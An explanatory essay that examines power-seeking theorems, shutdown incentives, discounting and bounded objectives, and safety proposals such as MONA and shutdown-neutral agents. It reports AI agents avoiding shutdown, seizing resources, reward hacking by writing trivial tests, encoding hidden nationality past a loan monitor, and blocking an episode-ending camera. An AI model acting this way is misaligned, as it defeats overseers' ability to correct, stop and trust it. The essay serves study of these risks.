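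Turner's example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does later changes what it sees. With a four-pixel image, dying leaves one possible observation history, while flipping a different pixel first leaves 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29. But the image has only 16 possible states, so if an objective ranks only the last image, survival leaves the agent at most 16 outcomes to choose from.

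Even a chess program seeks a kind of power within the game. A reader of Turner's essay described an experiment in which chess programs scored positions with random numbers. Programs that searched more moves ahead consistently beat those that searched fewer. They kept choosing moves that gave their pieces more freedom, because a branch that ends in more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number. Freedom of movement is useful for almost any goal on a chessboard, but it gives the program no power outside the game.

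### When shutdown ends the output

The 1/2 in the table is encouraging for tool AI, because output-directed objectives rank what the system produces and so belong in the last row. If only the sequence of outputs counts, a blank screen removes none of the sequences the machine could produce, so random objectives of this kind give it no general reason to prefer "on".

However, the 1/2 chance that "on" is best assumes that outputs after "off" still count. In the example, "off" means that the machine's actions no longer affect what it sees, but the machine keeps acting and the objective keeps ranking its actions. Real shutdown usually ends the output. When it does, "off" leads to one history, in which the machine produces nothing more, while "on" still leads to four. The chance that "on" is best then returns to 4/5, even though the objective ranks only outputs.

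An objective that adds up a score over many outputs can favour staying on. Suppose a theorem prover earns 3 points for every valid proof. It gets 3 points if it stops after one proof and 9 if it stays on for two more. The scoring rule covers only proofs, but the total also depends on whether anyone switches the prover off. If the prover can affect that, its objective has become world-directed.

Scoring each output separately avoids this. When someone asks the prover for a proof, it compares candidate proofs and returns the one that scores best. Whether the prover stays on afterwards doesn't affect the proof's validity. Omohundro's chess robot could be read as having either kind of objective.

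Suppose a prover's objective is its average score per proof. If it earns 3 points for every proof, its average is 3 whether it stops after one proof or three. But if it expects to score lower on the next problems because they are harder, it does better by stopping now. An objective over many outputs can therefore favour either shutdown or survival, depending on how it combines the scores.

### A system that only emits text

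A critic of Turner's work gave the example of a chatbot that talks to a customer. To keep shutdown out of the discussion, the critic assumed that no computer inside the world runs the chatbot and that its text simply appears at a fixed place in it.

Turner replied that there is no instrumental convergence in this case. Nothing that happens in the world expands or restricts the chatbot's ability to output text, so it can neither gain nor lose power in the theorem's sense. Mathematically, it is just an agent that writes one string after another into numbered slots. Most objectives would give it no particular reason to write strings that lead to humans losing control.

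The critic answered with an example objective, the total payments the company receives from the customer. Under that objective, the best text might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's computers, so that nobody can interfere with the payments. Turner replied that this was only one objective, and that instrumental convergence is a claim about most objectives.

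Turner was right about the meaning of the term, but the critic's example matters more to a designer. The absence of convergence means only that a randomly chosen objective is unlikely to favour dangerous text. A company might well choose to maximise payments, and its chatbot would then have a world-directed objective even though it only wrote text. So restricting a system to text doesn't make its objective output-directed.

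The two also disagreed about what would happen if the environment contained a log of everything the agent does. Each sequence of actions would then produce a different log, and therefore a different state. The numbers of outcomes would even out, as in the last row of the table, and convergence would disappear. The critic found this absurd, since an inert log should hardly change how a sensible agent behaves.

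Turner replied that most random objectives over the enlarged states would depend on the log, but he still expected convergence for the goals people want to give an AI system, because those are much more structured. He added that the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices after someone had blown the agent up, which an ordinary security camera would not do. So the log restores the balance only if outputs still count after shutdown, as in the off/on example.

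### Utilities that fit any behaviour

A second weakness of the 1/2 is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Karnofsky and Ngo point out. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the theorem, showed in 2018 how to construct one. Any policy maximises the utility function that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The construction works for a robot that constantly twitches, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A.

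The set of utilities over action histories therefore contains a huge number of useless objectives. Turner acknowledged that the best behaviour for a random one would look like random twitching. The 1/2 figure mostly reflects objectives that nobody would want to build, so it is weak evidence about the few worth building.

The same set also contains world-directed objectives rewritten as objectives about actions. In a deterministic world, any objective about the world can be rewritten this way, because the agent's actions determine everything that follows. For example, the objective "the last thing on the screen is b" becomes an objective that gives 1 to the action histories "on, a, b" and "on, b, b", and 0 to the other six. It now formally ranks only actions, but the machine still has to choose "on" to get the 1.

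A better test is to ask whether the ranking would change if the world responded differently to the same outputs. Suppose someone rewires the screen so that it shows b when the machine does a. A machine whose objective is to have b on the screen should now finish with a instead of b, while a machine whose objective is to finish with b should carry on as before, because its objective doesn't depend on the wiring. An objective is output-directed only if its ranking stays the same under such changes, so writing it as a function of outputs isn't enough.

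### Dreamland

The count also depends on how many outcomes shutdown contains. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that are each some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and once inside it can move from any state to any other in one step.

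If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by going left or right. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the off/on example, if "off" led to eight distinguishable dreams instead of one blank history, there would be twelve observation histories, four of them after "on", and the chance that "on" is best would fall from 4/5 to 1/3.

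Thorstad thinks this puts defenders of the theorem in a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all very similar and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting used to show that agents avoid shutdown. He is quite sympathetic to this reply.

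In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner discusses a similar objection, that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really five googolplex different states that look alike to us. Turner answers that the number of states depends on how the designers encode the agent's observations, not on opinion. If the agent receives a single "game over" screen, its reward function can't distinguish several versions of it. Turner accepts that optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately if the agent did receive five googolplex different screens.

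So Turner accepts the first half of the dilemma, at least for agents whose encodings distinguish the dreams. This does not give engineers the easy fix that Thorstad describes. Most of the relabelled reward functions favour Dreamland, but a program rewarded for umbrella sales gains nothing by counting sheep, however many kinds there are. Building Dreamland would therefore not make that program safe. Nor could the original count show that the program was dangerous, because that depends on what would raise umbrella sales.

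### From relabelled rewards to real systems

Thorstad makes a more general objection to relabelling. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the two main states on the left at 2 each, and those on the right at 1 each will shut itself down. Many relabelled versions of its values would lead it to go left or right instead, but the agent acts on the values it has. The other versions matter only if a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced them.

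He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more relabellings that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to become a criminal.

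Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that their "most" counts every relabelling equally, although some are more likely than others in practice. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their model does not include training, so it cannot show how hard this would be.

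Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligent system could learn morality far from perfectly and still conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence includes a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumours for research. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal.

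Thorstad's point about how far the theorem is from a catastrophe is stronger. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

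The theorem shows that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but it does not establish the last of these claims. Power, in the theorem's sense, means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales. An agent could value its options without being willing to harm everyone else to keep them.

According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow's results in *Instrumental Divergence* suggest that only a few means are convergent if we assume little about an AI system's designers: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer other agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep some options open also need not tend to keep as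 many open as possible.

These criticisms also limit how far the off/on example supports the case for tool AI. If we learn little from counting relabelled objectives about the danger of a real world-directed system, we also learn little about the safety of a real output-directed one. The better argument for output-directed objectives is the earlier point that money cannot make a string of symbols a valid proof. Because that point concerns a particular objective, it holds however many others there are.

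### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are also rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its settings, for example by swapping the utilities of two outcomes, can redirect it from the first set to the second.

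One example is a simplified Pac-Man game that can end in three ways: the ghost kills him, he eats an apple, or he eats a cherry. If the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, an agent that maximises utility lets the ghost kill Pac-Man. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes the agent choose that fruit instead. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two give the ghost the highest utility and four give it to a fruit.

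If there are n suitable and distinct ways to redirect a procedure from outcome set A to outcome set B, then at least n times as many of its settings favour B as favour A. The result also covers procedures that aren't perfect maximisers, such as a simple learning algorithm that tries several actions, estimates their rewards and then sticks with the best. It doesn't cover a procedure that always walks into the ghost, because no setting can redirect it.

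Turner and Tadepalli also show that the domain still matters without optimality. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over actions tends not to go down, because there are four other actions. If the player will die unless it goes down, reward functions over later outcomes tend to favour going down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. The first procedure still tends to let the player die, because it ranks actions without regard to what follows. It therefore does not seek power, but it is also not very useful.

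The paper says that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful" than retargetability over final outcomes. This claim is a serious challenge for tool AI, but the Montezuma example doesn't fully support it. The procedure in the example is useless at the game because good play depends on what happens next, but a proof can be valid and useful to a mathematician regardless of what happens afterward.

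The authors expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing system, could not explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for items in other rooms could not redirect it there. Go-Explore, a later system, probably could be redirected. They infer that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world, for most settings of the reward function. They acknowledge that this inference is partly speculative, because it assumes that different rewards would give the trained agent different internal goals.

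In May 2023, Turner added a note to his essay about the different kinds of utility function, calling the essay "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that he had confused reward with utility. In training, reward is usually a signal for adjusting the network, and the trained network need not have that reward as its goal. Real policies are also not optimal. He thought his paper with Tadepalli treated reward functions more realistically.

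Turner's objection is a good reason not to infer a trained network's goals from the reward its developers used. It has less force against a program that explicitly scores each option and returns the highest-scoring one, such as a chess program or the tool AI Karnofsky sketches. The domain of such a program's objective is written in its code, where anyone can check it. With a trained network, someone would first have to find out what standard, if any, it uses to choose its outputs.

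## How far ahead the objective looks

An agent that ranks states of the world has less use for power if its score will soon be final. A program scored on today's umbrella sales gains nothing from owning the rival shop next year. In the theorems on power-seeking, a single number, the discount rate γ, sets the horizon. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much, and at γ = 0.99, about nine tenths as much.

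### The power of a position

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the total discounted reward the agent collects from s onwards if it acts optimally for the reward function R. E averages this value over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. A state therefore has high POWER if an agent in it could do well at many goals.

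The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The weights of the later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides the total by that sum, which gives the average reward per future step, with nearer steps weighted more heavily.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanent shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. The lower right state in Turner and colleagues' map has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. Neither figure depends on γ. The POWER of the lower left state falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1, because the agent can spend only every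 second step in the upper left state. When that state has the higher reward, this limit matters more over a long run.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ (for rewards between 0 and 1). At γ = 0.99, a move the agent can undo on the next step therefore changes its POWER by at most 0.01. Over a long horizon, large changes in power come from moves that are hard to undo, and shutdown is the extreme case.

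### A choice between "off" and a hub

Suppose an agent can move either to a permanent "off" state or to a hub, where it spends one step before choosing one of three permanent states. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

If the agent chooses "off", it gets that state's reward, O, on every step. If it chooses the hub, it gets the hub's reward, H, for one step and then M, the best of the three permanent rewards, on every later step. The first step carries 1 − γ of the total weight, and all later steps together carry the remaining γ, so the hub is better when (1 − γ)H + γM is greater than O.

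O is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below a given number in that range equals that number. The chance that the hub is optimal is therefore the average of (1 − γ)H + γM. H averages 1/2, and M, the largest of three random numbers, averages 3/4, so the chance is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4.

| Discount rate γ | Chance that the hub is optimal |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.5 |
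| 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 |
| approaching 1 | 0.75 |

The hub has a POWER of 3/4 and "off" has a POWER of 1/2, whatever the discount rate. A shorter horizon therefore leaves the hub's POWER unchanged, but it weakens the agent's reason to go there, because a short-sighted agent mostly compares one step in "off" with one step in the hub, and each is equally likely to be better.

A fixed deadline works in much the same way. If the score counts only the first n steps after the choice, the agent spends 1/n of them in the hub, and the chance that the hub is optimal is 3/4 − 1/(4n). This chance is 0.5 for one step, 0.625 for two and 0.725 for ten. In this example, a discount rate of γ has the same effect as a deadline after 1/(1 − γ) steps.

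### Which results need a long horizon

Turner and colleagues' theorem about exact copies holds at every discount rate γ, but it allows for ties. If the rewards in their map are independent random numbers and γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state and is equally likely to go left or right.

Turner and colleagues' theorem about average reward covers only γ = 1, though part of it extends to slightly lower values of γ. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so a move that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left it to future work to show the same for the chance that a move is optimal.

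Thorstad applies the exact-copy theorem to shutdown in the eight-state map and concludes that most reward functions favour either side over shutdown at any discount rate. This conclusion is too strong, because neither side contains an exact copy of shutdown. An agent that shuts down receives that state's reward from the first step onwards, whereas an agent that goes left or right has to pass through an entrance state before it can settle there.

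The hub example has the same layout, but there a very short-sighted agent may favour shutdown under most versions of its reward function. The rewards 20, 19, 6, 4 and 0 can be assigned to "off", the hub and the three permanent states in 120 ways. At γ = 0.1, "off" is optimal in 66 of them: every case where its reward is 20 or 19, and 18 others. As γ approaches 1, "off" is optimal in only 30.

The discount rate also affects which moves count as seeking power. An appendix to Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), considers an agent that can move up, move down or stay where it is. Moving down leads to more POWER than moving up when γ is near 0, and to less when γ is near 1. Turner proves that at γ = 0, with independent random rewards and no chance events nearby, the most power-seeking move is the one that leads to the state with the most immediate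 successors. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, staying is always among the most power-seeking moves, because the agent can still reach everything later that it can reach now, and later rewards are not discounted.

A small example shows how the switch happens. One door leads to a lobby with exits to three rooms, all of which lead to the same permanent room. Another door leads to a lobby with two exits, each to a different permanent room. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of the first lobby is 3/4 − γ/4 and that of the second is 2/3, so the first has more POWER if γ is below 1/3 and less if γ is above it. As γ rises, the agent becomes more far-sighted, and having a choice of where to end up matters more than having many options on the next step.

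### Deadlines and speed

Gaining power usually takes more than one step. Suppose the agent must pass through k states, ending with the hub, before it reaches the three permanent states. The chance that this route is optimal is then 1/2 + γ^k/4. If each step takes a minute and γ is 0.9, the chance is 0.501 for an agent that needs 50 minutes, so the prospect of more options hardly affects its decision.

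An agent that works ten times faster needs only five minutes, and its chance is 0.648. To bring that back to 0.501, the designers would have to lower γ to about 0.35 per minute, which is like shortening a ten-minute deadline to about a minute and a half. This is a numerical example of Carlsmith's point that a faster system can be dangerous with a shorter horizon.

A system with a short horizon still has a reason to gain power it can use before the deadline. A program scored on umbrella sales until closing time could break into the weather app its customers use at nine in the morning, show them a false forecast of rain, and collect the extra sales by noon. It might also take payment for umbrellas the shop doesn't have, because the complaints would arrive the next day and wouldn't affect its score. So a short horizon can weaken the reason for large, slow grabs for power, but it also removes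 a reason to avoid harm that shows up after the deadline.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but never zero. At γ = 0.9, everything after the fiftieth step carries about 0.5% of the total weight. That is negligible if rewards are between 0 and 1, but a large enough late reward could still outweigh the earlier ones. A strict deadline gives later events no weight, as long as the system can't move the deadline.

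### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent whose objective counts only the rewards of the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its output, enters its rewards and can leave only by ending the episode.

The agent could affect the outside world only after the door opened, and by then its score would be final. It would therefore gain nothing from power over the outside world, however capable it was. It could still benefit from power over the operator, who might enter higher rewards if flattered or frightened.

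The weakest point of the design is that the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. During training, the reward always matches what the operator types, but it may also match what a log file shows a week later. An agent that concluded its reward came from the log file would have a reason to protect the file after the episode, and so to care about the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that their agent would eventually lose any such incentive, but they had to assume that, among sufficiently accurate explanations of the reward, those involving the outside world take more memory to compute.

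The agent is less capable because all its work has to fit into one episode in one room, and the operator has to be able to judge it there. The agent could help someone write a proof or improve an essay, but it couldn't run a field trial and learn from the results within the same episode. It would also have no reason to prefer a plan that worked well after the operator left over one that only looked good in the room.

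### Foresight from an overseer

A system that looks only one step ahead seems unfit for most useful work, since the benefits of early steps often come much later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed supplying the missing foresight from outside the system. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would be enough by itself.

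Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus the expected rewards for later ones. MONA trains it to maximise only the reward for the current action, as if the discount factor γ were 0. Part of that reward is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule. The estimate can take as long as necessary, but it must be made without observing how the action turns out.

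Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments that they built to provoke multi-step hacks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. In the first step, another language model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the reward was the share of those tests that the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better, held-back tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

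In the second environment, the model first had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. In this artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002 out of 1.

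The model trained without MONA had learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, and an otherwise identical English teacher doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

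The loan result is weaker evidence about evading monitors than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may have contributed little to this behavior. This doesn't affect the comparison with MONA, in which the model never learned to pass the information on.

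The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The episode was meant to end after one box, when the camera detected it falling. An agent could score with both boxes by first pushing one in front of the camera, and the second point made up for as many as 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but an agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval did not. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

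Approval has to come from judging the action in advance. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The horizon was still one step, but the model went back to hiding the nationality in the text's tone, because doing so now raised its immediate reward. An objective with a short horizon can therefore still depend on later consequences if the reward is calculated from them.

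This bears on Ngo's complaint that nobody had explained how a myopic system could become competent at long tasks. In MONA, the pressure to plan ahead comes from the overseer, so the overseer's foresight limits what the system learns. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of the move in advance, so MONA training would probably never have produced it. They expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, though they think it could still outperform humans. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather increase monitoring.

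The main objection to MONA is that it does nothing to prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The model also has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is. Designers can make this harder by keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but much of the useful work would require longer steps. MONA also removes the incentive for plans the overseer doesn't understand without removing the incentive for power. If the overseer thinks that acquiring more computers is a good idea, the agent will learn to acquire them.

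Farquhar and colleagues also point out that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks from training does not guarantee that the system won't carry them out. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A system might pick up long-term aims from another part of its training and pursue them even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

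### No preference between short and long runs

Elliott Thornley's proposal addresses only an agent's reason to survive, not how far ahead it looks. It starts from a theorem of his, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, try to press it, or leave it alone, and that cares about what happens as a result, not about the button itself. Under some fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is off. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore have no preference between the two.

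Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of a run until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer three coins to two in a ten-step run, but it would have no preference between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run. Suppose that bribing the operator to delay shutdown would cost the agent one coin, whether or not the operator kept the deal. The bribe would leave the agent with fewer coins at every length, and a longer run could not make up for this, so it should refuse to pay.

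In the newest experiments, from 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds where the agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training reward is lower for run lengths the agent has already chosen often, which encourages it to vary how long it runs.

- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one.
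- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures, though only in toy environments. A high score on the first measure is only partly reassuring, because even a fully neutral agent in a world with two lengths delays its shutdown in half of its runs. The hope is that it won't give up anything to do so.

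Thorstad's main objection is that these agents lose too much performance, which he calls a high "safety tax". He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that collects as many coins as it can at each length, but doesn't care which length it gets, ignores the benefit of a longer run.

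Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 2 in a long one. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and gets 2 coins. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and gets 1.5 on average, yet both have a perfect score for Usefulness. If the long run offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad notes that the loss in coins has no upper limit, though with two lengths it is always less than half of what the ordinary agent collects. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

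Neutrality is a serious handicap if the agent is supposed to keep itself going. It matters less if users decide how long a run lasts, which seems the natural arrangement for a tool. Users can then give the agent a long run whenever the work needs one, and it will collect as many coins as it can.

Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifices neutrality requires achieve much. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running in general and still stop on request, either because it respects what people want or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This would require less sacrifice than neutrality, but the system would have to care about people's wishes or about the harm, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where developers have failed to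 make it care.

Same-length preferences also don't shorten an agent's horizon. Among runs that all last ten years, an agent with these preferences may prefer those in which it controls more computers from the second year onwards. It could then have a strong reason to acquire the computers, even though it would have no reason to give anything up for an eleventh year.

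## Objectives limited in place, amount or effort

A deadline is one way to bound an objective. People who propose a small or modest goal for an AI system may have any of four other limits in mind, and the umbrella shop's program could have each of them.

| Limit | Example | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Sell as many umbrellas as possible in this shop | Anything, from anywhere, that brings more sales to the shop |
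| Amount | Sell fifty umbrellas | A better chance of reaching fifty |
| Certainty | Have at least a 95% chance of selling fifty | Nothing beyond 95%, but any plan that gets there will do |
| Effort | Sell what you can with £100 and one clerk | Better use of the £100 and the clerk |

A goal usually sounds small because it is limited in place or amount, but neither limit restricts how certain of success the program tries to be or how much effort it spends. A program that has to sell only fifty umbrellas in one shop can still raise its expected score by making the fiftieth sale more certain, however much effort that takes.

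### Resources from outside the region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent that cares about only part of the world. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and some actions use up or produce resources, which the agent can move between regions. Each region's final state has a utility, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible states have the same utility.

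The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a course of action in one region that replaces whatever it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits in with one of its optimal strategies. Then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region, because nothing in the objective counts against it.
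2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. The same holds for a region the agent cares about a little, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that region could matter. If ruining a town costs the agent at most 5 points and the town's resources earn it 8 points elsewhere, it will take them.

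Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to release one unit of energy, and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s and is indifferent to another region with four bits. Using only the first region, it can get at most two 1s, by destroying two of the 0s to change the other two. If it destroys the four bits in the second region instead, it can get four 1s, so every optimal strategy destroys the second region completely.

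Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet is in the same position, because its objective limits where results count but not where it gets resources. If the objective in the example were limited in amount, so that two 1s were enough, the agent could get them without touching the second region. But it would lose nothing by burning that region anyway, so the first theorem would still apply.

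In the model, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, maximises perfectly, knows what every action will do, and can take as many steps as it likes before stopping. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real maximisation is intractable, that there are no physical borders between regions, and that their model handles self-preservation only crudely. They still expect a powerful system that only approximates maximisation to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how.

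The second theorem does not apply when taking resources would use up more than the agent would gain. This is usually true of a shop's program, because police and other shopkeepers can get in the way, and the shop may close before the program benefits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would be true of a superintelligence, because the Earth is so rich in energy. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

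Thorstad finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that the designers set the weights. If the designers give the region where people live a large weight, the agent will bring resources into it.

The Bit Universe contains a partial answer to this. An agent that cares about a region also interferes with it, turning its bits into 1s whatever the inhabitants would prefer. Thorstad correctly replies that the theorems don't show that an AI's preferences would differ so much from ours. But his remedy gives up the limit on place. If a designer protects the town by giving it weight, the objective covers the town as well as the shop, and the designer has to specify what a good state of the town is.

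### One paperclip, one proof, one cauldron

Limits on amount fail in a different way, because the AI can keep trying to make sure it has met its target. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the goal in his paperclip example to making at least one paperclip. The AI still takes over the world, to check and recheck that the paperclip exists and to make spares in case it doesn't.

Soares used a similar case in a talk published in 2017. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares supposed that the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket may still raise the probability slightly, even though the goal sounds like one the broom can finish.

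Suppose ordinary work gives a 0.999 probability of success, and an extreme plan, such as seizing the waterworks, gives 0.9999. If success is worth 1, the extreme plan is worth 0.0009 more, so a maximiser will choose it unless the objective subtracts more than 0.0009 for the plan's drawbacks. If the objective covers only the cauldron, it subtracts nothing for what the broom does to the rest of the town.

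In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith replies that the silliness of the paperclip case shows how close to "free" Bostrom imagined a takeover to be. He asks the reader to imagine caring about two things, making one paperclip and spending the next week with family. Taking over the world to double-check the paperclip would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and construction. Staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip is easily the better choice, even for someone with no objection to anything the takeover involves. If the week with family is worth even a hundredth as much as the paperclip, it is worth about eleven times the 0.0009.

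The risk of failure has the same effect. If a failed takeover would lose the paperclip, a takeover must have a probability of success above 0.999/0.9999, or about 99.91%, to beat ordinary work. A powerful enough AI could avoid both drawbacks, as the classic argument assumes.

A limit on amount helps but is not enough. Once ordinary work gives a 0.999 probability of making a single paperclip, no plan can add more than 0.001, and any motive worth more than that can outweigh the gain. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for the opposite case, in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Swamping is easy to imagine with a goal that has no limit on amount. With a single paperclip, it requires an agent that gives almost no weight to anything else.

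This reassurance depends on the task being easy. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In Bostrom's version, the AI converts the whole solar system, including the people who wanted the answer. The objective is only one proof, so it is as limited in amount as the paperclip objective. But if ordinary work has a 0.2 chance of finding a proof and the extreme plan has a 0.7 chance, the difference of 0.5 may outweigh a week with the family.

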